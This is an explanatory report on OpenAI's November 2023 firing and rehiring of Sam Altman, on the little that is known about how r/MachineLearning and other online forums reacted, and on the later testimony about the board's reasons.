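# r/MachineLearning and the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

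## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what is r/MachineLearning?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board of directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Late the following Tuesday, after almost the entire staff had threatened to leave, the company took him back. Two other people held his job in the meantime. The directors gave one short reason in public without elaborating, which left room for theories about AI safety, the role of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and whether a nonprofit can really control a business that investors valued at about $80 billion.

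r/MachineLearning is a forum on the discussion site Reddit, where people who build and study machine-learning systems talk about research. It is not a forum about OpenAI, or about any company, and its rules steer some of the subjects that came up that week to other parts of the site.

### Who controlled the company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary, structured as a partnership, to raise capital without giving investors control. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit was the general partner, which manages the partnership, and investors and employees were limited partners, who only share in the proceeds. The subsidiary was usually called the capped-profit company because each limited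 partner agreed in advance to a cap on returns. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so one who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap went to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

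By 2023, OpenAI's board controlled its commercial business through a chain of legal entities. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the structure as it still stood in September 2025. The board governed the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which wholly owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the commercial side. Microsoft, the largest outside backer, held a minority economic interest in the capped-profit company at the bottom of this chain and had no seat on the board. Neither the investors nor the staff had a vote on who ran OpenAI. The structure lasted until October 2025, when Taylor (2025) announced a simpler one in *Built to benefit everyone*.

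### The six directors and the vote

OpenAI's board had six members at the start of November 2023. The investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Signed the termination | On the board after Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | No |
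| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | No |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Yes | No |

The vote to fire Altman took place on Thursday 16 November, a day before it became public. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reported that Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the termination that day, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives the same date. McCauley's vote came up again in May 2026, in the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, against Altman and the company. The jury watched parts of her video deposition,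 and the local news site Piedmont Exedra described her as a director who had voted to fire Altman. She had joined the board in November 2018.

OpenAI's bylaws, dated January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning. The board had six members, so the removal needed all four of the directors who signed. When the board had nine members, it would have needed five.

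### From Friday to Tuesday

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call at about noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. Within half an hour, Sutskever had called Brockman to tell him about it, and the public announcement followed shortly afterwards.

In that announcement, which OpenAI (2023) published on its website, the directors wrote that they had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work. They no longer had confidence in his ability to lead, they wrote. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive immediately while the board looked for a permanent one. Brockman would step down as chairman but stay at the company and report to the chief executive. The announcement listed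 only the four signatories as current directors, so he had also lost his board seat.

Brockman quit within hours, as did the senior researchers Aleksander Mądry, Szymon Sidor and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. At an all-staff meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Microsoft had received very little notice of any of this.

On Saturday, Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital, joined by other investors, began pressing for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, then let the deadline for doing so pass. In a text exchange from the days of the ouster, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," as Fortune (2026) reported. Lawyers later showed the exchange to the jury in Musk's lawsuit.

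Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Altman posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge and wrote "first and last time i ever wear one of these", which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) counted among several hints that he might return. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days before, planned to rehire both men.

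The board instead replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became the third chief executive in three days. Shear was apparently not the first choice. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had reportedly turned the job down, and Dario Amodei, who ran the rival laboratory Anthropic, had declined to discuss a possible merger of the two companies.

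Microsoft responded by offering Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them jobs in a new AI research subsidiary. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report, dates the offer to Sunday. Other accounts date it to Monday, since Nadella announced it around midnight in California. Employees who resigned in protest now had jobs waiting at Microsoft, which had already pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI.

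The employees' letter came out on Monday 20 November. Its signatories told the directors that they had "undermined our mission and our company" and lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They also accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and never producing evidence for its allegations against Altman. According to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), they demanded that the current directors appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", then all resign, and that Altman and Brockman get their jobs back. Otherwise the signatories would leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them that it had a place for everyone.

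The number of signatures rose through the day, which is why different figures still circulate. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported more than 500 names out of about 700 employees on Monday morning. By the afternoon, Engadget reported more than 700. The Financial Times report gives 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, by the end of the day, and some later accounts give 745. Those who signed were threatening to resign, but the threat was never tested, so nobody knows how many would have left. The directors were prepared to test it, according to a person with knowledge of the talks cited by The Irish Times.

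Murati and Sutskever both signed, although Sutskever had voted for the dismissal four days earlier. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote in a public post on Monday, adding that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do what he could to reunite it. The letter demanded that every director resign, but Sutskever, who was still a director, did not say that he would step down. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the only directors still holding out.

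The three came under pressure from several sides that Monday. Murati and other employees posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to many of them with hearts. Venture capitalists who had invested in the company looked into legal action. Less than a day after Shear's appointment, Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on him to quit. Nadella told broadcast interviewers he could not say who would be chief executive on Tuesday morning, but that he would back Altman either at OpenAI or inside Microsoft.

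Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, invited OpenAI's researchers to send him their CVs and offered to match their pay. Customers who wanted a second supplier approached OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Cohere. Late that night Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote to the staff that "intense discussions" would resume in the morning, "when everyone's had a little more sleep".

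The two sides reached agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. It was already Wednesday on the American east coast, and most chronologies date the reinstatement to 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, whom *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* calls "the sole holdover from the previous lineup". Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board.

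Altman did not get everything he and the staff had asked for. Neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat, one of the four directors who had fired him stayed on, and he accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. The directors' reasons for firing him were no clearer to the public on Wednesday than on Friday, and people have argued about them since.

### r/MachineLearning

Reddit consists of many thousands of topic forums, or subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Users post links or text, comment on posts, and vote to move them up or down the page. r/MachineLearning dates from 2009, six years before OpenAI was founded. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, an entry in a directory of online communities, describes it as a place for data scientists and machine-learning engineers and gives it roughly 3.1 million members, of whom about 82,000 had joined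 in the past year. The entry is undated, so it indicates the forum's general size but not its membership in November 2023. Membership is also a poor measure of how many people were reading or writing in a given week.

r/MachineLearning covers research and its applications. According to AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning*, an undated blog guide, posts must be relevant to machine learning, and users mark each title with a letter for the type of post: R for research, D for discussion, P for a project. Moderators remove memes, off-topic rants and abusive comments. They send beginners to r/learnmachinelearning or r/MLQuestions, people seeking career advice to r/cscareerquestions, and anyone who wants to talk about AGI to r/singularity. The Hive Index reproduces the same list of redirections from the forum's own description. Both sources describe the written rules, so they are poor evidence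 of what moderators allowed during the week of the crisis.

r/singularity takes its name from the idea that machine intelligence will at some point improve so fast that people can no longer follow it. Speculation about the long-run future of AI is its ordinary business, whereas on r/MachineLearning the same post may be off topic. r/OpenAI is about one company and its products, and r/ChatGPT about a single product, so most of what people need in order to join in there is to have used it.

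Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) offer a rough comparison of how busy these subreddits are in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust*. They reviewed about 90 subreddits and kept 39 that were active between the end of November 2022 and June 2025, a period that includes the week of the firing. They collected 1.9 million posts and kept about 230,000 that concerned generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. To find search terms, they first ran a topic model, a statistical method that picks out words that tend to occur together, on four of the subreddits. They chose r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI because they had the highest activity, and r/MachineLearning and r/ArtificialIntelligence as "broader AI-focused subreddits".

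That fits the way the rules divide topics between subreddits. A boardroom dispute at OpenAI was on topic at r/OpenAI. It was a borderline case at r/MachineLearning, because the company employed some of the best-known researchers in the field but the news contained no research. The theory that the board had been alarmed by a step towards AGI belonged on r/singularity, according to r/MachineLearning's own list.

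## What is known about the reaction on r/MachineLearning and elsewhere online?

There is little evidence available for this report on how r/MachineLearning reacted. The subreddit's threads about the firing were not available, so the report includes no quotations or vote counts and makes no claim about what most users thought or how strictly the moderators applied their rules to a boardroom story. An incomplete search found no press, scholarly or newsletter account of the discussion, though one may exist.

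People argued about the firing in many places online, and published work covers some of them. It discusses LinkedIn and X in some detail, mentions a few other subreddits in passing, and includes r/MachineLearning only as a small part of a study on another topic.

### LinkedIn and X

In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) studied how the AI industry pictures the future of its technology. They used controversy mapping, which traces who raises which issues in a public dispute, and chose Altman's firing because so many people were arguing about AI in public at once. They did not try to measure how many people sided with Altman or with the board.

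The researchers collected the LinkedIn posts on 14 December 2023. They searched for Altman's name as plain text, as a hashtag and as a tag of his account, and limited the results to the past month, which gave about 1,900 posts. They then mapped which hashtags appeared together and read ten posts from each major cluster. They also read the 50 posts tagging Altman that drew the most likes, comments and reposts.

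X had closed the interface that researchers used to collect posts, so the two instead ran six Google searches (for AI research, AI justice, AI safety, AI ethics, AI risk and AI harms) and compiled a list of 101 organisations from the results. For each organisation, they looked for three staff members with X accounts, following the order on its website, which mostly produced chief executives and managers. In the first week of January 2024, they collected these accounts' posts since 16 November.

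Only about 280 of the roughly 1,700 X posts mentioned Altman or OpenAI. The close reading covered even fewer, taking the four most-liked posts from each of the two most prominent accounts in every cluster.

Stanusch and Rogers describe three main "imaginaries", or widely shared pictures of where a technology is going. The first is longtermism, which here covers posts about AGI as a coming event that might end humanity, though the word usually refers to the ethical view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Some of these posts speculated about Q*, an OpenAI research project that press reports linked to the firing. Others argued that people must either align such a system with human values or prepare for extinction.

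The researchers call the second outlook "techno-hagiography", or hero-worship of Altman. LinkedIn users described him as a lone genius and a role model, and his return as a hero's victory. One post, in the researchers' paraphrase, portrayed him as a Hercules of technology.

The third is regulatory ambivalence. LinkedIn users doubted that governments were competent to regulate AI, and also thought the technology industry should govern itself better to avoid another crisis like this one.

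Stanusch and Rogers argue that all three outlooks serve the industry. Talk about a future superintelligence, or about Altman making history, draws attention away from the harm AI does now. They call this premediation. They use the term preclusion for regulatory ambivalence, in which the industry admits that a problem exists and then presents itself as the best candidate to solve it.

The data only partly support this interpretation. The posts show people talking in these ways, but to show that such talk pushed other issues aside, the researchers would have needed to compare them with a period or group without it. "The industry" also describes the posters only loosely. Many LinkedIn users used the news to advertise courses, companies or their own skills, and cryptocurrency enthusiasts joined in because Altman had invested in that field.

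The researchers found similar outlooks on X, but also more opposition to them. Some users wanted governments to regulate AI urgently and did not trust the industry's promises to regulate itself. Others objected to racism and to the dominance of white men in the industry's senior roles. They cited a senior OpenAI employee's since-deleted posts about Palestinians, which the company had not publicly addressed. Other posts discussed copyright and how little even insiders understand the systems they build. The researchers found no comparable discussion of AI's effects on the climate or working conditions.

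The sampling alone could explain why X appeared more critical of the industry than LinkedIn. The LinkedIn sample came from searches for Altman's name, and the researchers note that people on LinkedIn tag someone to be associated with him. The X sample came from organisations that turn up in searches for AI justice, AI ethics and AI harms, and their staff probably include critics of the industry. A search for Altman's admirers on X might have found just as many posts portraying him as a hero.

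The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state. It did not cover Reddit. The sample is in English and leans towards rich countries, and nobody outside the two platforms knows how they rank the posts they display. To protect users' privacy, the researchers removed names and paraphrased what people had written, so readers cannot check the original wording. They also do not count the posts for each outlook, so readers cannot tell whether hero-worship was common or just conspicuous.

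### The theories on other subreddits

The published record of Reddit's reaction that week is thinner and less scholarly. *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet jokes and trends, was last updated on 22 November 2023 and is still marked as under evaluation by the site. According to the entry, users of r/Futurology and r/technology discussed the announcement shortly after it came out. On the joke forum r/dankmemes, one user posted that if even Altman could lose his job, everyone else would certainly lose theirs. The post got a little over 380 upvotes in four days.

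On 20 November, a poster on r/singularity asked how Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, could possibly sit on OpenAI's board. Quora ran Poe, where users could build chatbots on top of other companies' models, and had recently begun sharing revenue with the people who built them. At its developer conference on 6 November, OpenAI had announced its own custom chatbots, called GPTs, and plans for a store. The poster concluded that D'Angelo had everything to lose from OpenAI's success, and that he and the two other outside directors had needed only Sutskever's support for a majority.

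On the same day, an X user suggested that, in that case, the board's phrase about candour might have meant that Altman had not warned D'Angelo that OpenAI was about to compete with him. That post had about 531,000 views when Know Your Meme captured it, and the r/singularity post had 142 comments, but these figures don't show how many readers agreed.

Parts of the theory are correct. D'Angelo did run Quora, the two products did overlap, and the outside directors did need Sutskever's vote. But a conflict of interest is only a possible motive. The r/singularity author offered no evidence that D'Angelo acted on it or that he brought three colleagues with him, and the theory requires both. The author admitted knowing nothing about the other two outside directors and guessed that they might have similar conflicts.

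The settlement also fits the theory poorly. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat when Altman returned, and it would be strange for Altman's side to accept this if they believed D'Angelo had wrecked the company to protect his own product. This does not refute the theory, because the negotiators may have needed someone from the old board and had little choice about whom. Know Your Meme's coverage ends too early to help settle the question, and the theory remains unproved.

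A second theory began on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where a commenter blamed Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz founded the software company Asana and is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The commenter noted that D'Angelo sat on Asana's board, that Toner had worked for Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, and that McCauley had ties to a research centre it had funded. The commenter inferred a split between Moskovitz and Altman. Moskovitz denied any involvement and said that the news had surprised him too. The theory has the same weakness as the one about D'Angelo, but to a greater degree, because it treats the fact that several people knew one another as evidence of a plan.

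An anonymous Reddit comment, supposedly from an insider, also circulated that weekend. One person who shared it called it speculation but found it plausible, having already thought that OpenAI's chatbot store was good for business and bad for safety. Another reader grew sceptical after looking through the account's other comments, which they thought did not sound like an insider's. The rumour is unverified, and it is not evidence about r/MachineLearning because the subreddit where it first appeared is unknown.

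### What two large studies of Reddit measured

Two research groups have analysed Reddit posts from a period that includes the firing. Only Pessianzadeh and colleagues, who studied trust in generative AI, included r/MachineLearning. Their counts for four of the subreddits show that little of their material came from r/MachineLearning.

| Subreddit | Posts collected | Posts kept as relevant to generative AI | Share kept |
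|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT | 402,353 | 109,448 | 27% |
| r/OpenAI | 73,004 | 18,262 | 25% |
| r/singularity | 77,729 | 9,111 | 12% |
| r/MachineLearning | 82,513 | 5,689 | 7% |

r/MachineLearning supplied about 2.5 per cent of the posts in the final analysis, and r/ChatGPT almost half. The low share for r/MachineLearning may partly reflect the filtering. The researchers dropped posts that authors or moderators had removed, and posts with no text of their own. A forum with strict rules, where people often just link to a paper, probably loses more posts to both filters.

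Paid annotators judged whether each of 2,690 posts expressed trust or distrust in generative AI or the companies that make it, with five annotators per post. The researchers tested several language models against these judgements and used the best, GPT-5.1, to label the full set. It classified 31 per cent of posts as expressing trust, 26 per cent as expressing distrust and 41 per cent as neither. Trust remained modestly more common than distrust over the whole period, but distrust rose sharply in late 2023, around OpenAI's developer conference.

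The study links that rise to the conference, which took place eleven days before the firing. Because it counts posts by month, its data cannot separate the effects of the two events. The design also excludes much of what people would have written about the firing. Annotators had instructions to ignore trust in people, so a post calling Altman a liar or the directors incompetent would not count unless it also judged the company or its technology. The search terms include OpenAI and ChatGPT but not Altman. Filtering would also have removed posts that only linked to the board's announcement, without any text.

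GPT-5.1 also guessed what kind of person was expressing the trust or distrust, and trust was more common among academics, software developers and technology professionals. r/MachineLearning presumably has many such users, but the result doesn't show how they reacted to the crisis. It pools people from all 39 subreddits over two and a half years, and it concerns their trust in AI. A researcher could trust a language model to write code and still think the board was right to fire Altman.

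The second study directly shows discussion of the firing, though on a different subreddit. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025. It used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks texts down into a limited set of recurring features. The network found 128 features without being given a list of topics. One was mentions of Sam Altman, which according to the paper mostly relate to the firing. Another was mentions of OpenAI, which mostly appeared together with mentions of Altman.

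The firing was discussed enough on r/ChatGPT that a method not designed to find it still detected it in three years of posts. The method gives extra weight to posts with many votes and comments, which suggests that people were reading and answering these posts as well as writing them. The study offers little else on the crisis. Dai and colleagues were interested in how ChatGPT became an ordinary product and how some users grew emotionally attached to it. The Altman posts fit neither topic, so they were left uncategorised, along with five other features.

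The researchers write that they do not study exactly what perspectives the subreddit expresses, so the Altman posts could be angry, amused or approving. They also acknowledge that their method of tracking trends is poorly suited to brief surges. It averages each feature over 30 days, which flattens a surge as short as the five-day crisis, and it looks for changes of direction only at the dates of twelve product releases.

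### Whether findings carry over from one forum to another

Evidence from LinkedIn, X and r/ChatGPT could stand in for the missing evidence from r/MachineLearning if forums about AI tended to react alike. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) offers a rough test of this on another subject. Bose, an independent researcher, compared the attention X users gave to two groups of accounts. The first group was executives, investors and AI researchers who were optimistic about AI and work, including Altman. The second was journalists and critics who wrote about lost jobs. In a sample of 96 posts, the optimists received about three times as much engagement on average, and adjusting for their larger followings narrowed but did not close the gap.

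Bose then tried the comparison on Reddit with 647 posts from ten subreddits. r/MachineLearning, r/artificial, r/OpenAI, r/ChatGPT and r/singularity represented the optimists, and five forums about jobs and working life represented the other side. The gap disappeared, with almost identical average engagement in the two groups.

One explanation for the missing effect on Reddit is that attention works differently on the two sites. X users follow individuals, while Reddit users vote within a community. But Bose also changed the method, selecting known people on X but whole forums on Reddit, where he filtered posts by keyword. An earlier attempt to use keywords on X had also found no gap, so the missing effect on Reddit may come from the keywords. The Reddit test also assigns r/MachineLearning and r/singularity to the same camp without checking that their users hold similar views, which further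 research on the reaction there would need to establish.

Bose therefore gives a reason to be cautious about applying results from X to Reddit, but does not prove that the two differ. Even results from elsewhere on Reddit would be a weak guide to r/MachineLearning. Dai and colleagues report that about half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT come from people who have never posted there before. A forum with so many newcomers could easily react to a change of chief executive differently from one where people discuss research. r/MachineLearning's rules also send some of the topics that were popular that week elsewhere.

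Theories about the crisis spread quickly between forums. The one about D'Angelo was on X and r/singularity on the same day, and the screenshot that brought the Moskovitz theory from Hacker News to X shows a comment only four minutes old. r/MachineLearning's users very probably came across both theories, but votes and views on other sites cannot show whether they believed them.

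## Did a dispute over safety cause the firing, and what was Sutskever's role?

A disagreement about how cautiously OpenAI should build and release AI probably did not cause the firing. Three of the four directors who voted for it, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, have since testified that Altman was dishonest. Some of the statements they distrusted were about safety, so the two explanations are easy to confuse. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He wrote the memo setting out the case against Altman, voted to fire him, and four days later signed the letter demanding his return.

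Most of this testimony comes from Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to see Altman as a liar, while OpenAI's lawyers asked questions that made the old board look careless. The jurors rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so they did not have to decide why the board acted.

### A disagreement over safety policy

People had good reason to suspect a conflict between safety and commercial goals. Altman had written to staff in 2019 about rival "tribes" inside OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI risks there, testified that she had watched the company move from research towards commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

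Musk encouraged the suspicion. At a conference soon after the firing, he said that Sutskever had "a strong moral compass" and that the world should know why he had wanted to fire Altman. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who had taught Sutskever, put the theory more simply in June 2024. In remarks that Fortune (2024) repeated, he said that people like Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety and people like Altman, who cared about profit, did not. But Musk had left the board in 2018 and Hinton never worked at OpenAI, so both were inferring a motive from what they knew of Sutskever's character.

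People closer to the decision denied this explanation from the start. On Saturday 18 November, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted over "malfeasance" or over the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Two days later Shear, the new chief executive, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust", as Fortune (2023) reported.

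Lightcap was not a director and had staff and customers to calm, and Shear had only just arrived. Toner's denial is stronger evidence because she cast one of the votes. She also had little to gain by denying a safety emergency, since it would have been easier to defend in public as a reason for the firing than distrust.

### Q*

On 22 November, just after the deal for Altman's return, press reports gave another explanation for his firing. Unnamed sources said OpenAI researchers had written to the board shortly beforehand about a discovery they thought could be dangerous. The reports linked the warning to Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a project on logical and mathematical reasoning. The system could reportedly solve maths problems at a schoolchild's level. Language models of the time often failed at such problems, and some researchers saw reliable reasoning as a step towards AGI.

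The reporters had not seen the letter, and a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received one. Sutskever had also been considering Altman's removal since 2022, which a warning sent in autumn 2023 cannot explain. The warning might have led the directors to act sooner, but the reasons they later gave under oath concerned Altman's conduct, not a discovery. Q* was a real project, but this explanation has the least support of any given for the firing.

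### Sutskever's position at the company

Sutskever also had a personal grievance. Bloomberg reported soon after the firing that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023 and that Sutskever had then appealed to several directors. Sutskever and his allies also reportedly objected to Altman's efforts to raise money for AI chips and other hardware because they thought he was using OpenAI's name unfairly.

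Sutskever partly confirmed the rivalry when lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces much of the session. His memo had accused Altman of "pitting Jakub against Ilya", referring to Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Asked what the lie had been, Sutskever said that Altman had told the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run. Pachocki resigned in protest on the night of the firing, so he evidently did not draw the same conclusion about Altman.

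However, rivalry can explain only one of the four votes, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had no jobs at OpenAI to protect. A demotion in October 2023 also cannot have given Sutskever the idea of removing Altman, which he had been considering for at least a year. He testified that he had waited because it had not seemed feasible. He needed a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one when several directors left in quick succession.

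This sequence also weakens the theory on r/singularity that D'Angelo organised the firing to protect his own chatbot business. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns. D'Angelo was still an active participant. Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely asked him for the memo, and remembered a request for screenshots.

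### Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how governments and companies signal their intentions about AI. In it, they compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman reprimanded Toner, and in November press reports presented the quarrel as a possible cause of the firing.

Sutskever took Altman's side in that quarrel. He testified that he had found the paper strange and that publishing it while on OpenAI's board was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and supported the idea at least once. Within weeks he voted with her to fire Altman, so the paper cannot have been his reason.

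It may have mattered more because of how Altman responded. Toner said in 2024 that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. If so, the episode was another reason to distrust him, and it threatened his critics' majority. If Toner had left, three of the five remaining directors could still have removed him. But if someone friendly to him had then taken her seat, his critics would have had only three of six votes, one short of a majority.

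### Distrust of Altman

The board's announcement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", and the directors have kept to that explanation. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", which she said concerned his honesty and his resistance to oversight. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She said the board had also heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty.

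Some of the complaints came from the directors' own experience. Toner said they learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She also said Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies. Zilis, who had left the board before the firing, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication over ChatGPT, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). She is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but she did not vote to fire Altman and so does not have that decision to defend.

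The most detailed accusations were in Sutskever's 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He told the lawyers that he had believed the right response was "termination". He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

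Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word. He collected the supporting screenshots after the outside directors asked for them. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) makes the preparation sound longer and more methodical than the deposition does.

Most or all of those screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever checked little of what she told him. He wrote, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman had once run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. His memo named several employees the directors might want to question, but he knew of no director who had done so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself,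 he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He called the process before the removal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

In a recorded deposition played at the trial in May 2026, Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". She described him as "creating chaos" and as sometimes deceptive with her and others. Murati had direct knowledge, and her testimony confirms part of the memo. But it does not give the directors a second, independent source, because much of what Sutskever told them had come from her.

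Murati also wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. A person can think that her boss misleads people and still expect his sudden removal to destroy the company. In June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The article also reports Toner's less flattering view that Murati had waited to see which side would win without realising that her own choice would shape the outcome.

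Altman denies being dishonest. He told the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that, under cross-examination, he refused to accept that the board had fired him for lying and spoke instead of miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Lightcap had given staff a similar explanation in 2023. Altman and the former directors agree that trust had broken down but disagree about whether he had deceived them.

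### What Altman said about safety reviews

The case of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the firing, shows how a complaint about honesty could also be a complaint about safety. Murati testified that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip review by the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same incident, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about senior executive Jason Kwon's opinion of the safety board.

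Murati complained that Altman had misreported what the lawyers said. Her complaint could be justified even if GPT-4 Turbo was harmless and the lawyers would have been right to let it through. A dispute over safety policy would have been about whether the model needed a review or was safe to release.

The evidence about the review itself is much weaker. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. He also admitted he had not really known whether Altman supported a review, although he had thought so at the time. He had not spoken to Kwon. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had learned no new facts that changed his view.

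At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model proved safe. His answer explains why the directors might have cared so much, but it is not evidence that the assumption was true.

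In 2024, Toner made the broader accusation that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. This would have been serious because the part-time directors were supposed to judge whether OpenAI was developing AI safely, and they relied on the chief executive to tell them what they could not inspect themselves. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the jury that behaviour like Altman's did not help a company reach a "grand goal" such as building AGI safely.

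Toner was right that the firing was about trust, but "it wasn't about AI safety" is too simple. The directors' concern about safety gave them a strong reason to mind being misled. They did not fire Altman because he wanted to release a particular model or spend less on safety research, and there is no good evidence that they did.

### The outside review

Altman's return came with an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which Taylor and Summers oversaw for the new board. The lawyers held dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the firing to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. They concluded that the board had not fired him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances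 or its statements to investors and customers. In their view, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That conclusion did not clear Altman of lying. A board can have the right to dismiss a chief executive without being required to, and OpenAI's summary left open whether he had misled anyone. The lawyers also criticised the directors for dismissing Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to respond, which fits Sutskever's description of a rushed process.

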